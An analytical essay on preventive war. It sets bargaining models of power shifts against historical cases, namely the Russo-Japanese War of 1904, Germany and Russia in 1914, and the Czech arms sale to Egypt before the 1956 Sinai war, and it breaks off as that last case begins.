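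The same kind of estimation could make the other state more fearful. If it has just fallen behind, it may see the shock as the start of a trend and expect to lose more. Levy similarly suggested that leaders take a fast rise as a sign of a large one. Whether uncertainty favours peace therefore depends partly on whether governments expect a sudden change to fade, last or continue.

### Borrowing against an uncertain rise

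Uncertainty can also make it harder to pay for peace. A rising state that cannot offer enough today might borrow against its future gains and give the money to its rival. Krainin, Ramsay and Wang examine this in *War with Sovereign Debt* by adding a bond market to the standard model. In one of their examples, a state that will have an even chance of winning a war next year has future benefits worth about nine times this year's entire prize, so models without borrowing leave out most of what it could offer.

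However, a state whose rise fails may be unable to repay its lenders. Suppose a state's probability of winning a war today is 0.10, war would destroy a fifth of the prize, and the discount factor is 0.95. If that probability is certain to rise to 0.50 next year, the state needs to borrow two years' revenue to satisfy its rival. At 5 per cent interest, it will owe 2.1 years' revenue next year, when its position will be worth 8, so the loan is safe.

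Now suppose the state has an even chance of rising to 0.90 or staying at 0.10. The expected rise is the same, so the rival requires the same payment. But if the rise fails, the state's position will be worth only 1.6, less than it owes. A lender who expects to recover nothing in that case has to ask for 4.2 if the rise succeeds. The premium increases as success becomes less likely, until the lenders refuse or the rising state prefers to fight.

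Krainin and colleagues conclude that, among shifts with the same expected size, the less likely and more extreme ones are more dangerous. *Preventive war and sovereign debt* (2022) later reports the same result. Krainin and colleagues suggest that a nuclear programme, which may well fail but would change a great deal if it succeeded, should cause conflict more often than a purchase of conventional weapons. High interest rates should also increase the danger because they make borrowing more expensive.

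This is consistent with the earlier point that a doubtful weapons programme is a weaker reason for war than one that is nearly finished, because the two comparisons hold different things constant. Making the same jump in power less likely reduces its expected size, and with it the motive for war. Krainin and colleagues make the jump less likely but also larger, so its expected size does not change. Without borrowing, the two versions would be equally dangerous in their model.

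The theory assumes that a state will repay its lenders whenever it can, even though it could not be trusted to keep paying its rival. Krainin and colleagues justify this assumption by arguing that a state that defaults may lose access to credit it will need later. The lenders must also be outside the conflict. If the money comes from states that the conflict could eventually reach, some shifts will still lead to war. This limits Powell's suggestion that a third party could buy off the declining state, because the governments with the most reason to pay are often nearby.

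### What should make a shift dangerous

In these models, the most important feature of a shift is still its size relative to what a war would destroy. A fast shift is more dangerous than a slow one of the same size because it leaves less time for compensation, but the difference shrinks if governments are very patient or can borrow cheaply.

The effect of visibility depends on whether the state can still be deterred. Before a programme begins, a state that knows its rival would notice has a reason not to start. Once the shift is under way and the state cannot or will not stop it, visibility gives the rival the warning it needs for a preventive attack. Secrecy may protect a programme that nobody suspects, but it can also leave a state that has no programme open to attack.

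A shift in power that depends on a few removable weapons should be easier to settle peacefully than one that depends on economic growth or on crossing a threshold. Uncertainty lowers the risk of war if it reduces the change in power that states expect. It raises the risk if it makes compensation impossible to provide or leaves a government unable to prove that it is not arming.

Historical cases can help distinguish these accounts. If states have attacked rivals that were arming openly, Debs and Monteiro's model is incomplete, at least for those wars. Wars that followed a long and well-understood decline would support Krainin's account. For testing Chadefaux's theory, the most useful evidence is whether the two governments tried to negotiate over the source of the shift and, if so, why they failed.

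## Levy's survey of declining power and war

Much of the discussion of preventive war in political science goes back to three works by Jack Levy. *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* (1987) defines the preventive motive and proposes conditions that should strengthen it. *Preventive War and Democratic Politics* (2008), his presidential address to the International Studies Association, examines whether democracies fight such wars. *Preventive War: Concept and Propositions* (2011), a short essay, restates his hypotheses and adds questions for future research.

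Levy reviewed earlier theories and historians' accounts of particular wars, and drew from them hypotheses about when a declining state is most likely to fight. He did not count how many power shifts ended in war. In *Research Summary* (2022), Levy says all three works aim to clarify what preventive war means and specify the conditions that make it likely. He has also studied several cases in detail and plans to combine this work in a book.

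### The hypotheses

Levy argues that leaders consider preventive war because they fear the future, so his hypotheses begin with the factors that make it look worse, first among them the size of the expected loss. He expects a complete power transition to be more dangerous than a limited shift. This need not contradict Powell's condition, which does not depend on one state overtaking another, because shifts in which a state overtakes its rival are often large.

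It also matters whether leaders expect the loss of power to last. Levy gives the example of Britain in the 1930s, which he studied with Norrin Ripsman. British leaders expected the balance to move back in their favour by the late 1930s, so they appeased Germany to gain time. This expectation discouraged a preventive war even though, in Levy's view, British officials underestimated the Nazi threat.

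The motive is also stronger if leaders expect the rising state to exploit its new strength, by going to war or threatening to. A long rivalry or an unresolved territorial dispute makes them more likely to expect this. Some leaders have even believed that war was coming anyway. Frederick the Great thought so before he began the Seven Years' War, and in 1912 the German chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, called a war "unavoidable" and wanted it soon. Britain let the United States overtake it at the end of the nineteenth century without going to war. One plausible reason is that British leaders did not expect the Americans to use their strength against them, though Levy does not test this.

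The declining state must also think it can win now with acceptable losses. Otto von Bismarck, the German chancellor, said that preventive war was "like suicide for fear of death". Levy uses this hypothesis to explain why weak states rarely attack stronger rivals whose lead is growing, though Japan's attack on the United States in 1941 is an important exception. But a better chance of victory does not always strengthen the motive. In a note to the 1987 article, Levy observes that a state with an enormous advantage over a weak but growing opponent faces no immediate threat, so it has less reason to act. The motive should be strongest in a state that is still ahead but can see its lead disappearing.

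Other states can change these estimates. German generals in 1914 were confident that for years to come they could beat Russia if it fought without allies, but feared that by 1917 they might lose to Russia and France together. Comparing only German and Russian strength would not reveal the shift that worried them. Leaders considering a limited strike, such as one on a nuclear plant, also have to judge whether the target will retaliate and how soon it could rebuild.

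War is less attractive if the declining state has other ways to protect itself, such as finding allies, buying weapons or reviving its economy. In 1987 Levy suspected that great powers would hesitate to rely on allies for long, since alliances are often short-lived and do not remove the source of the threat. States seem to prefer strengthening themselves to fighting. According to an article in Military Strategy Magazine, declining states have usually responded to a rising rival with measures such as buying more weapons and conscripting more soldiers.

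Following the political scientist Dale Copeland, Levy expects preventive war to be more likely in a world with two dominant powers than in one with several. With only two, a declining state has fewer potential allies. It also risks less by weakening itself in a war, because no third power is close enough in strength to take advantage.

Levy is less sure about speed. In 1987 he listed the expected rate of decline among the things that determine how strong the motive is. In 2011 he wrote only that speed "might" be important, because it makes the expected loss look larger and leaves less time for alternatives. If leaders already knew how far a rival would rise and had allies ready, Levy's argument would give them little reason to fear a fast rise more than a slow one. He includes an accommodation with the rival among the responses that need time, which is close to Powell's argument about compensation.

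### Democracy and attitudes to risk

Two governments that face the same decline may respond differently. In *Domestic Structure and Preventive War* (1992), Randall Schweller argued that no democracy had ever started a preventive war, whereas declining authoritarian leaders had preferred to do so. Levy questioned this claim in a study of Israel's attack on Egypt in 1956. He considers it too strong and finds it more plausible that democracies are only less likely to start such wars. Elected leaders face the political consequences of a war they begin now, but the harm from waiting may fall on their successors. In terms of the formal models, these leaders have a lower discount factor, which makes fighting now less worthwhile.

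Psychological experiments suggest that declining states may take more risks than this reasoning implies. People usually prefer a certain gain to a gamble whose average payoff is 20 or 30 per cent higher. When they face a certain loss, they tend to gamble even if the average loss from gambling is larger. A government that regards decline as a certain loss may therefore accept a risky war.

Levy pointed out in 1987 that the same finding should make a rising state cautious, since it can be nearly certain of gaining by waiting. This contradicts Organski's expectation that the challenger will start the war. However, the experiments tested individuals rather than cabinets, and Levy concedes that a leader's attitude to risk is hard to measure even in a single historical case.

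### Why Levy treats prevention as a motive

To call a war preventive, a historian has to decide how important the preventive motive must have been. If the motive was a necessary condition, the war would not have happened without it, but the war may have needed other causes too. Levy gives Israel's 1956 attack as an example. He knows of no war for which the motive was sufficient, so he treats it as one cause among several.

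Levy's remark about sufficiency is weaker evidence against the danger of power shifts than it may seem, because hardly anything is sufficient for war by itself. If a sudden shift raised the chance of war from 1 per cent to 10 per cent, it would be very dangerous, yet nine out of ten such shifts would not lead to war.

Decline can also lead to war in more than one way. Economic trouble may both weaken a country's army and cause unrest at home, and its government may then want a war to stop a rival and to unite its people. Levy notes that historians often attribute both fears, of a stronger rival and of unrest at home, to the German and Austro-Hungarian leaders of 1914. Even if declining states did fight more often than others, the fear of a stronger rival might explain only part of the difference.

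### The sudden shifts on Levy's list

In the 2011 essay, Levy named four expected sudden shifts that gave a rival a preventive motive:

- the completion of Russia's Trans-Siberian railway, which Japan feared in 1904
- the Russian army reforms and railway improvements due by 1917, which worried Germany in 1914
- the Czech arms sale to Egypt in 1955, which alarmed Israel
- Iraq's nuclear programme, which Israel attacked in 1981 and which American leaders gave as a reason for war in 1991 and 2003

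Levy chose these cases to illustrate a kind of change that the standard indices of national power miss. An attack or a war followed in every case, but he did not draw the cases from a complete list of sudden shifts.

Elsewhere in the essay, Levy mentions sudden shifts that did not lead to an attack. The United States did not use force to stop the Soviet Union or China from developing nuclear weapons, and in 1994 American leaders only debated a strike on North Korea's nuclear facilities. These cases make the record look much more mixed, but they are also just examples.

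Even in the cases on the list, the effect of the sudden shift can be hard to isolate. In 1904 Japan feared the growth of Russia's Far Eastern fleet and the fortification of Port Arthur as well as the railway. If Japan would have fought over the fleet and the port alone, the railway mattered less than its place on the list suggests.

### How often states act on the motive

The historian A. J. P. Taylor, whom Levy cites in the 1987 article, made the much bolder claim in *The Struggle for Mastery in Europe* that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Even if he was right, we would still need to know how many power shifts occurred to judge how dangerous they are. Suppose that a period had six wars, all of which began as preventive wars. As many as 60 per cent of the period's large power shifts may have led to war if there were ten of them, but at most 2 per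 cent if there were three hundred.

Lindley (2006), in *The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars*, examined a wider set of conflicts and found a much smaller share of such wars. His best estimate was that 29 per cent of the 79 major interstate wars between 1816 and 1997 were preemptive or preventive, with a range of 19 to 33 per cent depending on how he classified them. He assumed that a war was almost necessarily preemptive or preventive if a state content with the status quo attacked one that wanted to change it.

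This rule cannot distinguish preemption from prevention, and it misses preventive wars by states that want to change the status quo, a possibility Levy explored in his study of Germany in 1914. Lindley's figure is therefore too rough to refute Taylor, who in any case wrote only about great powers. It also has the same limitation as Taylor's claim, because Lindley counted wars rather than the power shifts that might have caused them.

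In *Windows of Opportunity* (1984), Richard Ned Lebow doubted that states often exploit a temporary military advantage. Levy replied that Lebow had mostly examined opportunities created by a favourable balance of power, whereas the preventive motive comes from fear of an approaching decline. The distinction matters because a state that expects to keep its advantage loses little by waiting. But if leaders knew that their advantage would soon disappear, they expected to decline, and their restraint would count against a strong link between decline and war.

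Lebow (2025) raises a broader doubt in his later book, *Why Nations Still Fight*, which examines all significant uses of armed force between states since 1945. In many cases he found no sign that the leaders who used force had considered the balance of power at all. He also found miscalculation in nearly three-quarters of the cases.

Leaders who ignore the present balance of power are unlikely to go to war over a forecast of the future one. If Lebow is right, the preventive motive probably explains fewer conflicts than the formal models might lead us to expect, though his findings don't rule it out in the remaining cases. A preventive war can also result from miscalculation, if leaders overestimate how powerful a rival will become.

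The histories Levy draws on can show that leaders feared decline and argued over whether to fight because of it. To learn how often such fears lead to war, a researcher would also have to find the power shifts that passed peacefully. Levy recognised this in 1987, and noted that a complete analysis would also have to include cases in which relative power did not change. Without those cases, nobody can tell whether war is more common when power is shifting.

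Bismarck blocked several of the German military's demands for preventive war. After he left office in 1890, the generals gradually gained influence, but German leaders still rejected their calls for preventive war in the crises of 1905, 1909 and 1912. A historian who looked only at a list of wars would see Germany acting on the preventive motive in 1914 but miss these earlier refusals.

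## Railways and the wars of 1904 and 1914

Two of the four sudden shifts in power on Levy's list came from Russia building railways, and each government they threatened was at war before the railways were finished.

A railway changes relative power by determining how much of an army can reach a given front and how soon. The change tends to come in jumps, because a line can carry no more traffic than its worst section allows. A missing bridge or a stretch with too few passing places may limit traffic on thousands of kilometres of good track. Rivals can follow the construction throughout, because nobody can hide a railway and the owner usually has to borrow publicly to build it.

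### Japan and Russia, 1904

Russia began the Trans-Siberian Railway in 1891 to connect its European provinces with Vladivostok on the Pacific. In 1896 China let Russia build a shortcut across Manchuria, the Chinese region north of Korea. Two years later Russia leased Port Arthur, a harbour at Manchuria's southern tip, and started a branch line to it. By 1903 trains were running over almost the whole route from Moscow to Port Arthur, a journey of more than 8,000 kilometres.

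The main gap in the Trans-Siberian Railway was at Lake Baikal in southern Siberia, where mountains come down to the shore. An icebreaking ferry carried trains across the lake for most of the year, but in midwinter the ice could stop it. When war with Japan began in February 1904, soldiers crossed about 40 kilometres of ice on foot or by sledge, and workers laid rails on the ice so that horses could pull wagons across. Engineers opened a line around the southern shore that September.

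The rest of the route was mostly single track. When war broke out, it could carry only three or four military trains a day in each direction, and troops from European Russia needed a month or more to reach Manchuria. Russia had fewer than 150,000 soldiers east of Lake Baikal, while Japan could field several hundred thousand close to home. By the end of the war, the railway was carrying a dozen or more military trains a day, and Russia had more troops in Manchuria than Japan did.

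Japanese commanders understood that the railway would shift the military balance toward Russia. In June 1903 Field Marshal Ōyama Iwao, chief of the army general staff, urged the Emperor to settle the future of Korea while Japan still had the advantage, because he expected Russia to gain the upper hand within a few years. But the navy minister, Yamamoto Gonnohyōe, doubted that Korea was worth a war, and the elder statesman Itō Hirobumi hoped for an agreement. When the government chose war in February 1904, even army planners put Japan's chances at about even.

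Japan's leaders also worried about the growth of Russia's Far Eastern fleet and the fortification of Port Arthur, according to Levy, who relies on the historian Ian Nish's *The Origins of the Russo-Japanese War* (1985). The fleet mattered because Japan could not land or supply an army on the mainland without controlling the sea. The two navies were fairly evenly matched in the Pacific, but Russia had five new battleships nearing completion in the Baltic. Japan assumed that ships from there could not reach Port Arthur before October 1904, according to the Center for Maritime Strategy's *Japan's Strategic Decision to Attack the Russian Fleet in Manchuria, 1904*. By attacking in February, it gave itself about eight months to deal with the Port Arthur squadron before reinforcements could arrive.

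Russia planned to keep building the fortress at Port Arthur until 1909, and much of the work had hardly begun when the war started. The unfinished fortress still held out until January 1905, and Japan suffered nearly 60,000 casualties taking it.

Japan therefore faced three shifts in Russia's favour. The railway around Lake Baikal was months from opening, the new battleships were about a year away, and the fortress needed another five years. The railway helps to explain why the army wanted to fight in 1904 rather than 1906, but the naval timetable was also a reason to fight that year. If the railway had already been complete, Japan would have faced a larger Russian army from the start and might not have dared to attack.

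### Why the talks over Korea failed

Russia had occupied Manchuria in 1900, during the Boxer uprising against foreigners in China. In April 1902 it promised China that it would withdraw in three stages. It carried out the first, but in April 1903 it missed the deadline for the second and made new demands. Japan's leaders had therefore just seen Russia break a promise about Manchuria when they opened negotiations with it that August.

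Japan offered to recognise Russia's railway interests in Manchuria if Russia recognised Japan's predominance in Korea. It also wanted both countries to respect China's territorial integrity, which would have limited what Russia could do in Manchuria. Russia replied in October that Manchuria did not concern Japan. It would accept much of what Japan wanted in Korea, but only if Japan made no military use of the country and agreed to a neutral zone covering roughly the northern third of it.

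The two sides exchanged proposals for four more months and moved somewhat closer. Japan sent its last offer on 13 January 1904 and waited three weeks without an answer. On 4 February its leaders decided to go to war. A Russian reply, apparently without the demand for a neutral zone, was then on its way, but it reached the Russian envoy in Tokyo only after Japan had broken off relations. Japanese torpedo boats attacked Port Arthur on the night of 8 February.

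Much of this looks like misjudgement. Tsar Nicholas II assumed that there would be no war unless he chose one, and many Russian officers had a low opinion of the Japanese army. The Tsar had also divided control of policy between his ministers and a new viceroy in the Far East, which slowed every reply. Korea mattered far less to Russia than to Japan, and the Tsar would probably have conceded Korea earlier if he had known that Japan was ready to fight.

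But a Russian concession over Korea would only have been a promise. Russia would still have had the railway, the port and an army in Manchuria, and two years later it could have reopened the question from a much stronger position. The Japanese foreign minister, Komura Jutarō, argued that a Russian hold on Manchuria would itself endanger Korea. This is Fearon's commitment problem, and it explains why Japan cared about the wording on Manchuria even though it was prepared to leave most of the region to Russia.

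A commitment problem alone does not fit the record either. Japan spent six months seeking a written agreement, which would have been pointless if its leaders thought no Russian promise could last. They may have wanted the talks partly to win foreign sympathy and gain time to finish their preparations, but Itō at least seems to have been sincere. Philip Streich and Levy considered the two explanations together in *Information, Commitment, and the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–1905*. The explanations also reinforce each other. Russia's misjudgement made it slow to offer terms, and the approaching shift in power made the delay intolerable to Japan. If the balance had been stable, Japan could have waited another month for the reply.

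In late 1903 the Russian war minister, Aleksei Kuropatkin, proposed that Russia give Port Arthur back to China and sell it the southern branch line in return for secure rights in northern Manchuria. This would have removed the source of the shift in power, the base and railway that most threatened Korea. Chadefaux expects states to strike this kind of bargain. Nicholas did not take up the proposal. Russia had spent heavily on the port, and abandoning it under pressure from Japan would have been humiliating. Russia could therefore have negotiated over the shift, but nobody put the offer to Japan.

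The peace treaty of September 1905 imposed similar terms. Japan took over the Port Arthur lease and most of the southern branch, and Russia recognised Japanese predominance in Korea. Here, despite Leventoğlu and Slantchev's doubts, fighting eased the commitment problem, because Japan had captured the assets that would have made Russia stronger.

Russia continued to grow stronger in the region after the war of 1904. In the following decade it laid a second track along much of the Trans-Siberian and built a new line to Vladivostok entirely on its own territory. Japan's army expected a war of revenge and planned for one, but the two governments divided Manchuria into spheres of influence in 1907 and became allies in 1916. The improved railway did not lead to another war, most likely because Japan now held the forward positions itself and Russia had turned its attention back to Europe. Both reasons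 suggest that a railway raises the risk of war mainly when it leads to something the two states are already disputing.

### Germany and Russia, 1914

Defeat in 1905 and the revolution that accompanied it left the Russian army in poor condition for several years. Germany's alarm by 1914 was therefore partly about the army's recovery and partly about its further expansion. Russia's "Great Programme", which became law in the summer of 1914, was to add much more artillery and nearly 470,000 men to the peacetime army by 1917, an increase of almost 40 per cent in manpower.

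France, Russia's ally, had meanwhile agreed to let Russia borrow up to 500 million francs a year on the Paris market for five years to build railways, on condition that Russia build the lines its general staff wanted for a war with Germany. In 1914 Russia could send about 360 trains a day towards its western frontier, and a full deployment took a month or more. It planned to reach about 560 trains a day by 1917. Most of its army would then have been ready to fight about eighteen days after mobilisation began, only a few days behind Germany's.

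Those two weeks mattered so much because of the German war plan. Germany expected to fight France and Russia at once, and meant to send about seven-eighths of its army west, defeat France in some six weeks, and then move its troops east by rail. The plan was named after Alfred von Schlieffen, a former chief of the general staff. *The Strategic Consequences of the World War* (The American Interest, 2014) explains that he and his followers believed Germany had to win quickly because it lacked the economic strength for a long war, especially if Britain joined its enemies. If Russia could attack in force in the third week, the small German army in the east might collapse before the campaign in France was over.

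The Russian railways thus threatened to push the balance past a threshold, although they would have changed the total strength of the two alliances only moderately. The threshold existed because of Germany's choice of war plan. If Germany had planned to defend its western border and fight mainly in the east, it would have had less to fear from a faster Russian deployment. Its general staff had kept such a plan for years but stopped updating it in 1913. This fits the argument in *When Are Power Shifts Dangerous?* that war is likely where the declining state has planned a war of manoeuvre.

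### What German leaders said

Moltke, the chief of the general staff, did not consistently press for an early war after calling for one in 1912. In February 1913 he wrote to his Austro-Hungarian counterpart that a war between Germans and Slavs was bound to come, but advised him to wait. By May 1914 he was telling his counterpart that any delay would reduce their chances, because they could not compete with Russia in numbers. According to the foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, Moltke told him that spring that Russia would complete its armaments in two or three years, that Germany was still more or less a match for its enemies, and that the government should bring about a preventive war soon. Jagow says he refused.

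The chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, was more ambivalent. In early June he told a Bavarian diplomat that some generals wanted a preventive war but that the Kaiser would not start one. On 7 July, nine days after a Serb nationalist killed the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, Bethmann Hollweg's aide Kurt Riezler recorded him as saying that the future belonged to Russia, which weighed on Germany like a nightmare. In 1918, after leaving office, he told a member of parliament that "in a certain sense it was a preventive war", and that the generals had said Germany could still fight without being defeated in 1914 but not two years later.

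Some of these sources are more reliable than others. Jagow wrote down Moltke's remarks after the war, when he had reason to blame the army. Historians have questioned whether Riezler rewrote his diary entries for July 1914. Bethmann Hollweg's later comment served his own defence, since a preventive war is easier to justify than a war of conquest. Jagow's letter of 18 July to the German ambassador in London is more reliable because he wrote it during the crisis. He warned that within a few years Russia would have its new soldiers, its Baltic fleet and its strategic railways, while Germany's alliance grew weaker. He added that he did not want a preventive war but that Germany should not avoid a fight if one came.

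Together, the documents show that German leaders expected decline, gave it a date and mentioned the railways. They don't show that the government decided in advance to start a war before 1917. Jagow's letter suggests that fear of Russia made him willing to run a risk he would otherwise have avoided, which is how Levy thinks the preventive motive usually works.

### What else led Germany to war

The crisis of July 1914 would not have happened without the assassination, and Germany would have faced a different crisis if Austria-Hungary, its only dependable ally, had been secure. Austria-Hungary saw Serbia as a threat to its survival and asked for German support against it. The German government promised that support on 5 and 6 July. It hoped for a quick local war that Russia would stay out of, but accepted the danger of a larger one.

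The Strategy Bridge's *A Re-Examination of the Schlieffen Plan* attributes the German general staff's decision to causes including nationalism, militarism, a belief in the offensive, optimism about winning now and pessimism about winning later. The belief in the offensive also affects how large a shift in power appears. Van Evera (1984) writes in *Cult of the Offensive* that Europeans expected a short, decisive war, which Bethmann Hollweg called a "brief storm". They largely ignored evidence from recent wars, including the Russo-Japanese War, that modern weapons favoured the defender.

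In Powell's terms, this belief lowered the expected destructiveness of war, *d*. If German leaders thought that a war would destroy a tenth of what was at stake, an expected fall of just over 11 percentage points in their chance of winning would have been enough to make every peaceful deal fail. If they had foreseen a four-year war that destroyed half of it or more, no shift in power could have had that effect. A belief in the offensive also makes the shift look bigger, because when armies expect to win by attacking, a modest change in numbers or in speed of deployment may seem to decide the whole war.

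Germany was rich, but domestic politics limited its alternatives to war. The historian Niall Ferguson argues that Germany could and should have spent more on defence before 1914, but that the structure of its public finances prevented it (passage reproduced in Schools History's *Niall Ferguson on finance and the causes of the war*). The individual German states kept most direct taxes for themselves, and conservatives in parliament resisted new national ones. Ferguson calls this constraint a root cause of the war.

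Patrick McDonald's *Complicating Commitment* (2011) argues that a government with large revenues from sources other than taxes, such as profits from state-owned railways, can arm without much bargaining with its legislature. Its rivals then have less reason to believe that it will show restraint. The Russian state owned most of the country's railways, had a monopoly on vodka, and could borrow in Paris. On this account, Germany feared partly that it would fall behind in an arms race because it lacked the political means to use its wealth to keep up.

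Germany also helped bring about the shift it feared. In 1913 it passed its largest peacetime army increase. France responded by extending military service from two years to three, and Russia worked out the details of the Great Programme. The historian Adam Tooze, quoted in The Overshoot's *Russia's Industrialization and WWI*, says this land arms race directly drove the outbreak of war, rather than the better-known naval race with Britain.

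### What historians dispute about 1914

In the 1960s Fritz Fischer argued that German leaders wanted war in order to dominate Europe, and had been preparing for it since at least 1912. This need not conflict with the evidence of preventive thinking, because a government that wants conquests also has reason to attack before its victims grow stronger. On Fischer's account, however, the Russian programme only set a deadline of 1917 for a war Germany already wanted, whereas if the government mainly wanted to keep what it had, the programme may have been its reason for fighting at all.

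Historians have since moved some way from Fischer and now give more weight to decisions in Vienna, St Petersburg and Belgrade. According to *July 1914 revisited and revised* (Williamson, Levy and Vasquez, 2014), the idea of full German responsibility took hold within weeks of the invasion of Belgium and is only now eroding. If the war came mainly from Austria-Hungary's fear of Serbia, the Russian railways explain why Germany gave its ally such broad support but not how the crisis began.

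Harrison (2014), in *Myths of the Great War*, rejects the claim that war broke out inadvertently, an older view that blames rigid timetables and blunders. Levy also gives mismanagement a limited role. He concluded that war was already likely by the time of the assassination, given the alliances, the leaders' interests and their problems at home. Leaders still had some room to manoeuvre, though less as the crisis went on. This supports the preventive account only in part, because a high risk of war could have had other causes.

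In *Better Now Than Later* (2014), Jack Snyder argued that all the continental great powers thought 1914 was a good year to fight and were more pessimistic about fighting later. Relative power cannot be about to shift against all of them at once, so a simple commitment problem could not explain this. Snyder proposed that each government focused on different parts of a complicated military balance, and that trying to stop unfavourable shifts with threats left them to choose between war now and war later. In *Correspondence* (2015), Snyder and Levy debated whether every power really did prefer 1914 as the year to fight.

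Russia is the hardest country to fit into Snyder's argument. Its army was due to be much stronger in three years, and its ministers knew it. Russia may have been content to fight in 1914 because it was sure of French help and hopeful of British help, but that doesn't mean it preferred war in 1914 to war in 1917. If Russia would rather have waited, the usual explanation of the war as preventive, with Germany as the declining state, can still hold, but it must also explain why Russia did not wait.

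### Why Russia did not buy time

A rising state that understands its position should avoid confrontation until its rise is complete, so Levy asked why Russian leaders confronted Germany in July 1914 when their programme had barely begun. German leaders had earlier worried about being attacked before their battle fleet was ready. They feared that Britain might destroy it in harbour, as the British had attacked the Danish fleet at Copenhagen in 1807. Levy suggested that one side in 1914 may have misread the shift in power, that the two sides may have been looking at different kinds of military strength, or that domestic politics may have outweighed strategy. He returned to the question with the historian William Mulligan in *Shifting Power, Preventive Logic, and the Response of the Target* (2017).

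To gain time, Russia gave way in 1909 to a German demand that it accept Austria-Hungary's annexation of Bosnia, and it avoided war again during the Balkan conflicts of 1912 and 1913. By 1914 its ministers thought this policy had failed. At a meeting on 24 July the foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, argued that earlier concessions had only encouraged Germany. The agriculture minister, Aleksandr Krivoshein, conceded that rearmament was incomplete but said firmness offered the best hope of peace. They were trying to deter Germany, but if German leaders saw the crisis as a last good opportunity, a firm stand was unlikely to deter them and would provide the war that some of their generals wanted.

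Waiting also had disadvantages for Russia. If Austria-Hungary crushed Serbia, Russia would lose its main friend in the Balkans, and France might doubt Russia's value as an ally. Russia's position on the Black Sea was also getting worse, because the Ottoman Empire was about to receive two modern battleships from British yards that would outclass anything Russia had there. A state can be rising against one rival while it declines against another. The formal models leave this out because they consider only two states and a single balance between them.

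In the models, war comes even though the rising state makes the best offer it can. Russia made no such offer in July 1914. It proposed talks about Serbia and might have accepted a limited punishment of the Serbs, but it offered Germany nothing in return for keeping the peace until 1917. The war therefore cannot show that no deal would have been enough to prevent it.

### Could Germany and Russia have bargained over the programme?

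The obvious bargain was for Russia to slow or limit its programme, but the two governments never seriously discussed this. The obstacles Chadefaux identifies explain much of the failure. Russia was arming against Austria-Hungary and the Ottoman Empire as well as Germany, so keeping a promise to Germany would have weakened it against the other two. The railways were also a condition of French loans and a large part of Russia's value to France. In peacetime, the lines to the west could carry grain.

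An earlier attempt at a general agreement had failed partly over how to measure military strength. At the Hague peace conference of 1899, which Nicholas II had proposed, Russia asked the powers to stop enlarging their armies for five years. A German delegate objected that the number of soldiers was only one element of a country's strength, and that others, including its railways, could still grow. Russia could have improved its position under a limit on troops just by laying track, but limiting track too would have required it to hold back its economy.

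### Comparing the two wars with the model

Both shifts took years, and each government that feared one had a rough date for its completion. They were sudden in that much of the military benefit would come at the end. This is truer of the Japanese case, because closing the break in the railway at Lake Baikal removed one obstacle on one route. The Russian programme of 1914 would have added soldiers, guns and railway lines over about three years, and it looked sudden mainly because of its effect on one German timetable.

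It is harder to judge whether either shift was large enough to meet Powell's condition, since nobody recorded the necessary probabilities. Japan's even odds in 1904 allow a rough estimate. If its leaders expected a war to destroy a fifth of what was at stake, their chance of winning would have had to fall below 25 per cent to rule out every deal. Such a fall is plausible, given that Russia's railway capacity was about to grow several times over. The war partly tested Japan's forecast, because the line improved as Japan had feared, in about eighteen months. However, Russia worked on it with wartime urgency, so the change would probably have come more slowly in peacetime.

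The German forecast that Russia's army would be unbeatable by 1917 never had such a test. Russia was in revolution that year, but it had been through almost three years of a war that Germany had helped to start. The army's early performance is mixed evidence. Russian troops entered East Prussia in mid-August 1914, sooner than the Germans had expected, and Moltke sent two corps east from the campaign in France. But the German army in the east destroyed one of the two invading armies before those reinforcements arrived.

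War could also remove the threat to Japan more easily than the threat to Germany. Japan could seize and hold Port Arthur and the branch line. Germany would have had to defeat Russia outright to take over its railway network, and the German plan began with an attack on France. The preventive motive therefore led much more directly to a limited war over particular assets in 1904 than to the general war of 1914.

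In 1905 Russia was losing to Japan and fighting a revolution at home, and its army could have offered France little help. Germany had rarely had a better opportunity for war, but it did not attack. When it went to war in 1914, its odds were worse, but its leaders thought they were about to worsen further. This difference supports Levy's view that expected decline matters more than a present advantage, over Lebow's. But it is only one comparison, and no crisis in 1905 was as grave as the one that followed the assassination of Franz Ferdinand.

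## The Czech arms sale to Egypt and the Sinai war of 1956

A state that buys weapons abroad can gain strength much faster than one that has to build a railway. On 27 September 1955, Egypt's leader, Gamal Abdel Nasser, announced that he was buying a large quantity of Soviet weapons through Czechoslovakia. This purchase came closer to an all-at-once change than any other conventional shift on Levy's list. Thirteen months after the announcement, Israel attacked Egypt in the Sinai Peninsula, with help from France and Britain.

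### What Egypt bought

By the time war broke out, Egypt had received about 200 tanks, mostly T-34s, 100 self-propelled guns, more than 200 armoured troop carriers and some 500 artillery pieces. It also had about 120 MiG-15 jet fighters, 50 Il-28 jet bombers, two destroyers and 12 torpedo boats. Press reports often got the details wrong. JTA's *Egypt Receives 200 MIG Fighters, Fifty Bombers, Correspondent Reports* repeated a Belgian newspaper's list that included six submarines. Laron (2007), in *Cutting the Gordian Knot*, used Czech and Soviet archives to show that the agreed list had no submarines or heavy tanks, although Nasser had pressed for both.

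Egypt's existing forces were modest. In October 1955 Time's *Arms & the Man* counted 32 British Centurion tanks, which it called obsolescent, and 37 jets, and noted that Israel's army was more than twice the size of Egypt's. JTA's *Washington Allegations on Israel's Armed Strength Are Refuted* credited Egypt with another 300 Sherman tanks, and Israel with fewer than half as many. That report presented Israel's side of a dispute over whether it needed more arms, so it may overstate Egypt's lead. Israel had around 50 jet fighters, none a match for the MiG-15, and no jet bombers.

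The new weapons would therefore add far more to Egypt's air force than to its tank force. Israel's prime minister, David Ben-Gurion, worried most about the bombers, because they could reach Israeli cities within minutes. Israeli planners thought Egypt would need roughly six to eight months to absorb the weapons, so it might be ready to attack by spring or summer 1956.

Israel had helped cause the shift it feared, much as Germany had before 1914. On 28 February 1955, its forces raided the Egyptian-controlled Gaza Strip and killed more than thirty Egyptian soldiers. According to Laron, Egypt had sought Soviet-bloc arms for years, but serious negotiations began only after the raid. Nasser told the Soviet ambassador that he feared further Israeli attacks. He was also alarmed by the Baghdad Pact, a Western-backed alliance that threatened to isolate Egypt.

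Egypt kept the negotiations secret until it signed the contract, mainly because it feared how the West would react. Delivery was much harder to hide, but the threat of attack still did not deter Nasser, contrary to what Debs and Monteiro's model would suggest. This was probably because he expected Israeli attacks whether or not he bought weapons.

### Why Israel did not attack at once

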